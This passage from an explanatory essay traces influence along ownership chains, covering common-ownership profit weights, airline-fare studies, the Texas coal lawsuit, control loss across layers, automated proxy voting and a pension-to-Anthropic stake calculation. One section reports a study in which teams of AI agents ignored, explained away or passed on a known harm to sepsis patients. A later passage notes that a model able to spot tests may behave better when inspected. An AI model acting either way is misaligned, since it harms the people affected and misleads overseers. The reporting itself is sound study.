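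Proportional control can also give absurd results. Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of both companies, and the other 99 per cent of A belongs to people who each own 0.001 per cent of it and nothing in B. The formula gives a κ of 0.91, which implies that the fund's influence leads A's managers to treat B nearly as part of the same business, even though the fund would lose almost any contested vote.

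O'Brien (2019), one of the formula's inventors, acknowledges this gap in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, describing knowledge of how ownership translates into control as "unsettled". Vravosinos (2023), in *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition*, says the standard formula has important deficiencies and proposes a model in which shareholders bargain over what each company does. One version of the model gives results that contradict the standard ones. It also provides an argument for requiring institutional investors to be passive.

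### The dispute over airline fares

Most of the disputed evidence comes from U.S. airlines, where large investors often held stakes in several carriers that flew the same routes. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, calls a working paper she posted with José Azar and Martin Schmalz in 2014 potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership reduces competition.

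The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the squares. Two companies with half the market each score 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. To allow for common ownership, we multiply the two companies' shares together and then by κ, once for each company, and add both results to the index. With a κ of 0.5, this adds 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 50, or 2,500 points.

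American antitrust authorities at the time presumed that a merger was likely to enhance market power if it added more than 200 points to the index of market concentration in an already concentrated market. In *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) found that common ownership added ten times as much in the airline industry. They then compared fares on the same routes over time, using data from 2001 to 2014. Fares rose on routes where common ownership rose, and the estimates implied that average fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than under separate ownership.

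A correlation like this could have many causes, so the study also examined BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009. The deal combined two large portfolios of airline shares, and BlackRock presumably didn't buy a huge fund manager because of fares on particular routes. Fares still rose more on routes where the deal increased common ownership more.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disagreed in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They argued that the correlation came from market shares, which are part of the measure, and not from who owned the airlines. For example, if two airlines go from 50 per cent of a route each to 80 and 20 per cent, the addition for common ownership falls from 2,500 to 1,600 points, even if no investor buys or sells any stock. Whatever changed the market shares, such as a new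 timetable or a bankruptcy, may also have changed fares.

The critics relied on "placebo" tests, which check whether the correlation survives when the measure no longer reflects real differences in ownership. The original team rejected the critics' conclusion, and in the team's reply Schmalz and Tecu call the tests its "supposed factual basis". The BlackRock deal is the better answer to the objection because it changed ownership directly. But its effect on each route's measure depended on the market shares there, so routes with different mixes of airlines might have had different fares even without the deal.

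*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, by Azar and Xavier Vives, complicates the original result by separating an investor's stakes in rival airlines from her stakes in other industries. Someone who owns shares in the whole economy may want lower fares, because cheaper travel leaves people and businesses with more to spend elsewhere. The paper reports that fares rose with common ownership within the airline industry and fell with common ownership across industries. They also fell with common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and rose with common ownership by other shareholders.

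If that is right, blaming index funds in general for expensive flights is a mistake. It also suggests that a calculation limited to rival companies leaves out some of what the owners care about. But the evidence is another set of correlations from the same industry, and it does not show whether managers respond to their shareholders' other holdings at all.

### American companies since 1980

In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) calculated profit weights for the companies in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2017. The average weight rose from about 0.2 to nearly 0.7. The average covers all pairs of companies, and most pairs don't compete, so it measures what owners would want if the companies did compete, rather than how much competition has weakened.

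The increase came mainly from indexing and diversification. In their 2019 working paper, Backus and colleagues stress that it was part of a long shift towards holding many companies, and that the growth of BlackRock and Vanguard was only the latest step. Differences between companies depended particularly on how many of their shares individual investors held. The formula gives individuals' small stakes almost no weight, so the more shares individuals hold, the more weight the large investors' wishes get.

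Some of the calculated weights were above 1. If the fund owns 10 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, and A has no other large shareholder, A's κ is (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.1), or 2. A's managers should then be willing to lose $1.90 so that B gains $1, for example by selling B supplies far below cost. Economists call this tunnelling, and it would take money from A's small shareholders. Taken literally, the formula implies that over 10 per cent of S&P 500 companies were doing it by 2017.

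*Common Ownership in America* calls such predictions "unrealistically strong" and takes them as a sign that the theory of corporate governance is missing something. This seems right, since minority shareholders would surely have noticed tunnelling on that scale. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson also tested the theory in the breakfast cereal market, and found that ordinary competition explained companies' prices better than full common ownership weights did. An average of 0.7 is therefore best read as the incentive managers would have if they cared only about their large shareholders' portfolios.

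### A route through managers' pay

It is fair to ask how the incentive would reach the people who set prices. Fund managers don't discuss individual air fares with airlines, and an airline's pricing staff probably don't know what else its shareholders own.

Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz propose an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023). An investor who owns a single company wants its chief executive's pay to depend heavily on profits, so that the executive works hard to cut costs and win customers from rivals. An investor who owns the whole industry has less reason to push for such pay, because part of the extra profit comes at the expense of her other companies. The executive then does less to cut costs, so costs and prices stay higher.

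Nobody in this account has to mention prices or rivals. An investor can put less effort into the pay plan, as one would expect anyway from an index fund manager who has a few days a year for each company. The pricing staff can keep maximising the company's profit, given its costs.

Antón and colleagues found that executives' pay was less sensitive to performance in companies with more common ownership. Part of their evidence comes from comparing companies before and after a change in common ownership with companies the change did not affect. This supports the link between ownership and pay, but the link from pay to prices relies more on their model, which they show is consistent with earlier findings, including those on airlines. If those findings are wrong, the pay result could still be right, but it would matter less for customers.

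If a common owner gives up all control, the standard formula removes her from the calculation and κ falls. But in the pay theory, a passive owner can weaken competition *because* she is passive, so stopping her from voting or talking to managers might not help.

### The Texas case

In the most prominent court case about common ownership, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024. An amended complaint two months later raised the number of states suing to 13. The states allege that the three managers used their shares in nine coal producers to push those companies to produce less coal. According to the complaint, the managers together held between 24.94 and 34.19 per cent of each of seven producers, and 10.85 and 8.30 per cent of the other two.

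The states rely on what the managers did with those shares. The managers joined climate initiatives whose members promised to use their investments to reduce emissions, and they pressed coal companies about emissions. BlackRock and State Street also allegedly voted against directors over poor disclosure of climate risks. The states say that between 2019 and 2022 the nine companies' output fell 18 to 19 per cent and market prices rose 21 to 25 per cent, while private producers in one of the two coal markets at issue increased output.

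In August 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the claims proceed in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true. American law exempts shares bought solely for investment, but only if the owner doesn't use them "by voting or otherwise" to substantially reduce competition. The court held that the managers would lose this protection if they acted as alleged. It also noted that a shareholder can break the law without having control, and cited a Supreme Court case in which a 23 per cent stake was enough.

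The ruling is far from a finding that the managers conspired. ESG Today reports that the court acknowledged a lack of direct evidence of a conspiracy and called the circumstantial evidence "a close call". The managers deny coordinating or telling any producer to cut output, according to Claims Journal (2026). They also say that coal output rose in the years covered by the lawsuit. Both sides' figures could be accurate, because American output slumped in 2020 and then partly recovered, so whether it rose or fell depends on the starting year. BlackRock blames the decline on falling demand from power plants.

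Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* lists commitments that bind Vanguard for five years. It may not urge companies to cut their carbon emissions, or try to influence them by threatening to sell their shares. It must also make commercially reasonable efforts to offer investors a choice of voting policy, so its growing Investor Choice programme is now partly a legal obligation.

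The case continues against BlackRock and State Street. In March they asked the judge to throw out many of the remaining claims, arguing that electricity buyers are too far removed from the coal market to recover damages. The two sides had finished exchanging arguments by 5 May, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, which lists no ruling since. Republican attorneys general brought the lawsuit, led by Texas, but Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that a Democrat won the November election for Texas attorney general. Texas could withdraw under him before trial, but the other states could carry on.

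Even a win for the states would do little to confirm the theory behind the profit weight, because they accuse the asset managers of deliberately using votes, meetings and public promises to weaken competition. If common ownership weakens competition only through executive pay that depends little on performance, there may be no such conduct to prove, and the exemption for investors would probably apply.

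### Recording influence that nobody intended

A list of votes would not show this kind of influence. In the first example, the fund owns only 10 per cent of each company and could lose every vote, yet its holdings might still lead both companies to charge more. Neither the fund's staff nor the people whose money it invests need to want higher prices for this to happen.

Higher fares could easily leave the teacher with the pension worse off. If her index fund has the same stake in every airline, and higher fares add $1 billion to their combined profits, her share, one hundred-millionth, is $10. She loses more than that if she buys tickets that would have cost over $200 and now cost 5 per cent more. Saying that she or the fund has "influence over fares" would suggest that someone wanted the higher fares and got them.

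A researcher should therefore list each large investor's stakes in a company's main rivals, and calculate κ under several assumptions about control. If the results run from 0 to 0.5, the range is more informative than the midpoint. The researcher should not add κ to the total of who controls the company, because κ isn't a share of the votes and the total already includes the investor's votes. The researcher should record it separately as an effect of the pattern of holdings, unless votes, meetings or messages show that someone was trying to bring it about.

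## What each layer loses, and what automation changes

Common ownership may raise prices without anyone intending it. Conversely, an owner sometimes wants something and has the votes to get it, but the company at the bottom of the chain does something else. To account for this, a researcher also needs to know each layer's retention, the share of the intentions from above that it carries out.

Retention can differ widely from the size of a stake. A parent that owns every share in a subsidiary controls it fully under all the rules for combining stakes, but if the subsidiary's managers carry out only seven of every ten instructions, retention is 70 per cent. A pension fund may own no part of its asset manager, yet have a contract under which the manager follows the fund's voting policy almost perfectly.

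### How losses compound

The idea comes from an attempt to explain why firms don't grow for ever. In Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), each subordinate satisfies a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions. If a hierarchy has *n* levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

A = aⁿ⁻¹

The exponent is *n* − 1 because the person at the top loses nothing. The teacher's wish to avoid weapons passes through her pension fund, the asset manager, the listed parent and the holding company to the subsidiary, which has to act on it. Williamson would count six levels, including her, so the exponent is five. If each of the five layers below her retains 90 per cent of what it receives, 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of what she and savers like her want gets through.

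In his model, the loss raises a firm's unit costs as it adds levels of management. If every manager supervises ten people and *a* is 0.9, adding a level multiplies the workforce by ten but useful output by only nine, so the wage cost of each unit rises by about 11 per cent. Eventually the firm would spend more on another level than it would earn from it.

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's two reasons for expecting a loss at every level. One is distortion, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett illustrated by having people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy. After eighteen copies it was recognisably a cat. The other is limited attention, since a manager with more subordinates gives each of them less detailed instructions. Both losses occur even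 when everyone shares the same aims, and conflicting aims make them worse.

Reports also lose accuracy on the way up. If they pass through the same five layers with the same independent losses, the top will receive a correct report of a carried-out instruction only about 35 per cent of the time (0.59 × 0.59). Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that this can trap superiors, who can't find out what has gone wrong without reliable information. They conjecture from a simulation that every organization ends up in this trap, even in a stable environment. A simulation is weak support for such a broad claim, but the trap is still a good reason to check a subsidiary directly instead of relying on what its parent reports.

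### Supervision and the kind of instruction

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the loss depends on how supervision works. A worker who knows the supervisor comes round at ten can work hard then and take it easy for the rest of the day, but one who can't tell when the supervisor is watching has to work as if a check could come at any moment. Calvo and Wellisz found that when checks are unpredictable in this way, the number of levels doesn't limit the firm's size.

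Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, which they say needs bold extra assumptions, and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. The dispute is about whether firms have a maximum size. For tracing influence, it is enough that retention can change with supervision, so nobody should assume 90 per cent retention without checking. Surprise checks discourage slacking, but someone who has misunderstood an instruction will carry it out wrongly even when watched.

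The kind of control also affects how much is lost. The management scholar William Ouchi used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare output control, where a superior looks at results, with behaviour control, where a superior looks at how people work. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. This suggests that "sell no services to weapons makers" will travel further down a chain than "take ethics seriously", because anyone can check the customer list. But the data describe how people supervised each other, so they don't show how much of a particular order is lost at each level.

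*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels to test remedies such as mentoring and a second line of command. It concluded that where one unit's work depends on another's, control has to be good at every level. Ownership chains have this kind of dependence, since each layer can act only on what the one above passes down.

### When to multiply

Williamson's formula multiplies the retention figures along the chain, while the competing weakest-link rule takes the lowest one. Probability theory settles the choice in favor of multiplication for retention, but not for control.

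Suppose 100 instructions go down a chain of three layers, and each layer would fail to carry out ten of them. If all three fail on the same ten, 90 instructions get through. If they fail on thirty different ones, only 70 do. If the failures are independent, so that failing at one layer makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the expected number is 0.9³ × 100, or about 73. In general, if layer *i* carries out an instruction with probability pᵢ, the chance P that all *n* layers do so lies within these limits:

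max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

A chain of ownership can be no more reliable than its least reliable layer. Multiplying the reliabilities of the layers gives the right figure for the whole chain when their failures are independent. Otherwise, the true figure can be higher or lower.

| Layers at 90% each | Lowest possible | Independent failures | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
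| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 35% | 90% |

Failures overlap when every layer resists the same instructions, such as expensive ones, and affect different instructions when the layers object for different reasons. For example, a pension fund's lawyers may block one request, the asset manager may drop another because its other clients disagree, and the company may find a third technically impossible.

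Errors grow in a straight line with the length of the chain when layers fail on different instructions. Five layers that each lose ten of the original 100 leave 50, the lowest figure in the table. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller say that errors grow this way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call that illogical, since an instruction that is already garbled can't be lost again, but this objection doesn't apply when each layer garbles different instructions.

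A researcher can multiply the layers' success rates without assuming independence by scoring each layer only on the instructions that reached it intact. Suppose the trustees carry out 90 of 100 instructions, the asset manager carries out 85 of those 90, and the company carries out 80 of those 85. The three rates are 90, 94.4 and 94.1 per cent, and their product is exactly 80 per cent, however the failures are related. A researcher who tests each layer separately, with fresh instructions, might find 90 per cent at every layer, multiply the rates, and wrongly report 73 per cent for the whole chain. The theorem on compound votes needs independence for a similar reason.

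### Relays that repeat and relays that correct

Engineers have the same problem with signals. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes through five relays, each with a 10 per cent chance of reversing it. The message arrives correctly with probability (1 + 0.8⁵)/2, or about 66 per cent. This is a little higher than the 59 per cent chance that no relay makes an error, because an even number of errors cancels out. It is still not much better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

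Sending the message three times helps, and it helps more if the relays correct errors before they pile up. If the relays only repeat what they receive and the final receiver takes the majority of the three copies, the answer is right 74 per cent of the time. If every relay takes the majority itself and sends out three new copies, the chance of an error at each step falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent, and the final answer is right about 87 per cent of the time.

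In information theory, a link's capacity is the most information it can carry per signal while keeping errors as rare as one likes. A link that flips one signal in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits. If five such links are joined by relays that repeat each signal as they receive it, the chain's capacity falls to 0.08 bits. If each relay instead decodes the whole message, removes the errors and encodes it again, the chain can carry 0.53 bits, the capacity of its weakest link. This adds delay, because it works only for long messages and each relay has to wait for enough of the message to decode it.

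In an organization, people can correct errors by checking against the original instruction instead of extra copies, especially if its reasons and a few examples stay attached. An asset manager's staff can then notice that a summary has dropped the word "not". But a relay can't recover something that no surviving copy contains, and a manager who dislikes an instruction may not want to correct errors in it.

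Language models in a chain can pass on and add to each other's errors. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Amr Mohamed and colleagues had models translate texts back and forth many times. Distortion built up over the passes, although more restrictive prompts reduced it. Translating a text is not the same as carrying out an order, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of an order survives in a company, but it shows that replacing people with software doesn't by itself stop losses from compounding.

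### Ballots that go out by default

Automated layers were common in shareholder voting long before language models. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis has a voting platform that fills in a fund's ballot with recommendations and submits it on a date the fund has chosen, usually four days before the meeting, unless someone intervenes. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) covers 25,046 funds that used the platform between 2011 and 2017. On average, the funds submitted 36 per cent of their ballots by hand, and the software submitted the rest.

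Critics call this robo-voting. Doyle (2018), writing about research by the American Council for Capital Formation, counted 175 asset managers, with over $5 trillion between them, that voted with the proxy adviser ISS more than 95 per cent of the time. Daly of the SEC concedes that the regulator may have encouraged the habit, because managers came to see an adviser's recommendations as protection against legal trouble.

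An automatic ballot can reflect the fund's own choices as well as the adviser's. In the Glass Lewis data, about 80 per cent of funds had a custom policy, a set of rules that the fund worked out with the adviser in advance and the software then applied.

| Automatic ballots that matched Glass Lewis's standard advice on every item | No custom policy | Custom policy |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 95.4% | 74.5% |
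| Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | About 95% | 58.6% |
| Meetings with a governance proposal | About 95% | 62.6% |

So a fund can depart from the standard advice without anyone there reading the ballot, and still vote as it decided to months earlier. Funds with custom policies also concentrated more of their manual votes on contested meetings. This is the best evidence that automation can preserve an intention, at least when someone has written it down. However, Hu and colleagues could not see the policies, so they couldn't test whether the adviser applied them correctly. The intentions were also the funds' own, which may differ from those of the savers.

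Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther checked an adviser more directly, as Souther describes in ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor*. They gave a language model ISS's published guidelines and the text of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, and asked it to recommend a vote for or against each. Its recommendations matched ISS's about 74 per cent of the time.

The 74 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of its own policy ISS retained, because the model may have misread some guidelines and others were too vague to imply an answer. In 2010 fewer than 15 per cent of the guidelines that applied to these proposals called for a case-by-case decision, but by 2021 nearly 45 per cent did. A more worrying finding is that ISS was more likely to oppose proposals the model supported when the company had hired a governance consultant. Lee and Souther can't say why, and they don't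 claim that anyone bought a recommendation. Still, a pattern in the disagreements gives an auditor a better lead than the overall rate does.

Proxy advisers still matter. *Staying Alive*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that directors whom ISS opposed in 2026 received 12.6 percentage points less support than those it backed, although shareholders may simply have shared ISS's objections. Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing policy guidelines in 2027 and offer only customized advice, which will leave outsiders with less to compare its recommendations with.

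### What people still decide at JPMorgan

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers' recommendations for American companies and turned to Proxy IQ, an AI platform it had built. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues) describes Proxy IQ as a tool that manages voting, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives portfolio managers recommendations. Torrenzano (2026) wrote in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that the firm, which manages over $7 trillion, would "rely solely" on the platform.

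That overstates the change. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), dated April, leave a good deal to people:

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The voting rules | Regional committees of senior staff, who approve them every year |
| Items with a fixed rule | The rule, unless staff override it and keep a record |
| Executive pay, environmental and social proposals, mergers, contested elections | Staff, case by case, with portfolio managers deciding the votes referred to them |
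| Some index funds, and some votes where the firm has a conflict of interest | Possibly an outside voting service |

Different portfolio managers may vote their clients' shares in opposite ways. Formally, this layer is not automated for the most disputed votes. In practice, it could become automated if portfolio managers accepted nearly every recommendation without reading the documents behind it. A researcher could not detect this from the override records alone, because JPMorgan defines an override as a departure from the firm's guidelines. The researcher would also need to know how often staff departed from Proxy IQ's recommendations.

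Bringing the work in-house removes one organization from the chain, which should help if each layer loses something. Torrenzano objects that JPMorgan has made itself the new gatekeeper. The bank also does business with many of the companies concerned, and its guidelines mention cases where a company is a client or where the bank is advising on a merger under shareholder vote. The bank says it handles such cases by following its fixed rules, excluding some staff or sending the vote to an outside party. Even neutral software doesn't remove this problem, because people at the bank write the rules and choose what the software reads.

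Wells Fargo's wealth management arm also launched an internal voting system three weeks later, according to *Proxy Advisors* (2026). Daly has welcomed AI as a help with large portfolios, but Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he does not want it to replace human judgment. According to ESG Dive, he also said firms would need to supervise the output and make their systems transparent, auditable and consistent.

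### Standing instructions from small shareholders

A standing instruction automates the layer closest to the owner. An individual shareholder tells a company once to vote her shares as the board recommends, and software does so at every later meeting. SEC staff cleared such a programme for ExxonMobil in September 2025. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Tesla followed a year later, and that any company may now copy Tesla's version. Companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 season.

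Standing instructions appeal to boards because they could raise turnout among individuals, who vote far fewer of their shares than institutions, which vote roughly 77 per cent. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast at Goldman Sachs went against $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, while holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. Per 100 shares, that is about 50 in favour, 25 against and 25 absent. If all the absent shareholders had given standing instructions to vote with the board, the count would have been 75 to 25, and opposition would have fallen from 33 to 25 per cent without anyone who voted changing their mind. Real enrolment would be much lower.

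Software can carry out such an instruction with nearly 100 per cent retention. But the instruction contains very little about what the shareholder wants, because the shareholder gave it before anyone knew what the board would recommend. Goldman's shareholders can change their vote on a particular proposal, so those who keep reading the papers give up nothing. For those who stop reading, high retention mainly preserves their decision to defer to the board. SEC staff said in October that companies needn't offer alternatives, such as an instruction to oppose the board, although a programme may, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations.

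### A team of agents in the subsidiary

In the layer below the shareholder vote, the subsidiary's staff turn the parent's goals into work. Suppose AI agents (language models that can use tools and act on their own) replace most of the staff, with one agent dividing the tasks among the others.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something close to this. They asked for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The program could not meet both goals, so whoever built it had to choose between them.

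In some runs, a single agent built the program. In others, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents, all running on the same model. A second task also had conflicting goals: to build a news recommender that would attract many views but show little misinformation. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models, all of which now have successors. The table shows how the teams' safety scores differed from the single agents', in percentage points.

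| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

The teams did worse throughout, but a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the other. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and nearly the smallest on the other.

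Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the analysis allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is good but not conclusive evidence that these behaviours explain the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random and a language model identified them from the transcripts. For the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

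Each coding agent could carry out its instructions perfectly while the team failed to do what a single agent would have done. An auditor who scored the agents separately might give each one 100 per cent, and multiplying those scores would give 100 per cent for the subsidiary. The loss happened when the manager agent divided the job, because "catch nearly all the sepsis cases" applies to the whole program and was not part of any agent's share. The auditor therefore has to calculate retention for such a layer by comparing the final result with the original instruction.

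Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat sometimes helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This resembles a relay that corrects errors, since the lead has the original goal and sees the final output.

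The size of these gaps won't carry over to a real subsidiary. In both tasks, more safety meant less success on the business goal, so one could say the teams chose a different compromise. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard. That is reasonable for studying what teamwork changes, but it doesn't show what an owner would have wanted. In ten further tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, and the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

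### Does software follow orders better than people?

Automation could plausibly raise retention. A program applies the same rule to the first ballot and the three-thousandth. It gains nothing from a bigger office or a quiet life, the usual reasons managers drift from what owners want. It can also work from the full text of an instruction, where a busy executive would rely on a remembered summary. The custom voting policies are a working example, and they used much simpler software than today's.

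The case is strongest for instructions that are clear and easy to check. When an instruction is vague, a human manager might ask what the owner meant, while software may fill the gaps without asking, and in the same way every time. Software can also obey the wrong layer. If an asset manager's software follows the manager's policy exactly, and that policy ignores what savers want, the software's retention is 100 per cent but the savers' wishes still have no effect. The losses between the teacher and her trustees, and between the trustees and the asset manager, would remain.

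The same model may also serve several layers. An asset manager might use it to vote, the parent to plan investment and the subsidiary to run operations. Shared blind spots can make the layers' failures overlap, which raises the chance that a single instruction gets through all of them. If three layers each let 90 per cent of instructions through, 90 per cent get through all three when the layers fail on exactly the same instructions, compared with 73 per cent when their failures are independent.

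Using the same model in two layers is a problem when one layer is supposed to check the other. Suppose the subsidiary gets 10 per cent of instructions wrong, and the parent's software misses a tenth of the errors it reviews. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, only 1 per cent of instructions go wrong unnoticed. If both layers use one model and have identical blind spots, the parent misses every error and the figure is 10 per cent. The reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed, and helped little. This is consistent with the concern about shared models but doesn't confirm it, because the study had no teams with mixed models.

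A shared model can also make many chains fail on the same day. An update by its developer might change how hundreds of funds vote, or how their companies carry out the results, without anyone in those chains having decided on the change. The funds would still not be a single voter, since two funds can give the same model opposite policies, as they can with a proxy adviser. But the map of owners should name the model and its supplier for each automated layer, so that a researcher can see where either appears more than once.

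### How to estimate a layer's retention

The simplest way to measure a layer's retention is to audit a sample of the instructions that reached it and count how many it carried out. If it carried out 180 of 200, retention is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

Contested votes need a larger sample and should be reported separately, because an overall retention figure can hide what happens to them. Suppose an asset manager has instructions for 1,000 votes and follows all 950 on routine items but only 20 of the 50 on contested ones. Overall retention is 97 per cent, but it is 40 per cent on the contested items, where anyone's influence might matter.

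In layers where people review software, records of overrides are useful but hard to interpret alone. A reviewer who changes 1 per cent of recommendations may be supervising excellent software, or may be approving everything that isn't absurd. The firm can find out which by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 35 out of 50, they miss about 30 per cent of errors. If the software errs 5 per cent of the time, and planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, about 1.5 per cent of decisions would still be wrong after review. The firm must remove any planted error that gets through before it takes effect.

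An audit can still give a layer credit for something it would have done anyway. A manager that backs nearly every board will seem obedient to a client who wants to back boards, and disobedient to a client who doesn't, without having listened to either. Test instructions avoid this. Give the layer an instruction and, in a matching case, its opposite, and calculate

d = share of "oppose" votes when told to oppose − share of "oppose" votes when told to support

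Suppose the manager opposes a pay plan in 70 per cent of cases when told to oppose it and in 10 per cent when told to support it. The difference, *d*, is 60 per cent, which is the part of the manager's behaviour that responds to the client. These differences multiply exactly along a chain of yes-or-no decisions, as long as each layer responds only to what the layer directly above tells it. If the trustees' *d* is 90 per cent, the two layers together have a *d* of 54 per cent. For the five relays that each flip one message in ten, *d* is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, which is a better measure of influence than the 66 per cent of messages that arrive correctly.

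Automation makes this test much easier. A stewardship team can't redo last year's votes under reversed instructions with no memory of what it did the first time. With software, a firm can rerun old ballots under both sets of instructions without casting a vote. For a subsidiary's operations, where a false order could do damage, the firm can run a copy of the system on simulated work.

The test cases have to look like ordinary ones because, as Calvo and Wellisz argued, staff who can recognise an inspection may behave better during it. A language model that can tell a test from real work may do the same. The firm also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaces the model or someone rewrites its instructions, because the earlier retention figure was measured on the old version.

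## A full calculation, from a pension saver to an AI company

A teacher whose pension fund invests through BlackRock can own a little of Anthropic, even if none of her funds has ever bought its shares. BlackRock's funds hold shares in Alphabet, Alphabet owns Google, and Google holds a large stake in Anthropic.

### The five links

No public document gives one saver's stake, so the two links closest to the teacher are assumptions. Suppose her pension fund has a million members with equal savings, and supplies 1 per cent of the money BlackRock's clients have in Alphabet. If the fund is worth $100 billion, she has $100,000 in it, of which about $3,100 is in Alphabet.

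Alphabet has three classes of shares, one of which, Class C, carries no votes. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5.82 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 836 million Class B shares with ten votes each, as of April. Together they carry 14.18 billion votes.

The calculation therefore needs one percentage for BlackRock's share of the money and another for its share of the votes. Simply Wall St, an investor data service, reports that BlackRock holds 6.69 per cent of all Alphabet's shares. PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot* lists 442 million voting shares at the end of 2025, which works out at 3.1 per cent of the votes. Alphabet's own table gives 2.5 per cent, because it relies on a filing from February 2024. In that filing, BlackRock had sole voting power over about 90 per cent of its shares, so 3.1 per cent may slightly overstate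 the votes it casts itself.

For the last link, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's final prospectus of November. Google owns 13.4 per cent of the company, or about 1.77 billion shares, all of them non-voting Class N shares.

| Link | Money | Votes passed on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher to pension fund | 1 in a million | None | Assumed |
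| Pension fund to BlackRock's Alphabet holding | 1% | None | Assumed |
| BlackRock to Alphabet | 6.69% | 3.1% | Data services |
| Alphabet to Google | 100% | 100% | Proxy statement |
| Google to Anthropic | 13.4% | None | Final prospectus |

### What she owns

Multiplying the money column gives her share of Anthropic's profits:

0.000001 × 0.01 × 0.0669 × 1 × 0.134 ≈ 0.00000000009

That is 9 parts in 100 billion, or 1.2 of Google's Anthropic shares, worth $98 at the offer price of $83. She will not receive this as cash because Anthropic plans no dividends, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But one layer higher, Alphabet has already reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, according to Lichtenberg, and her part of that is about $78 before tax.

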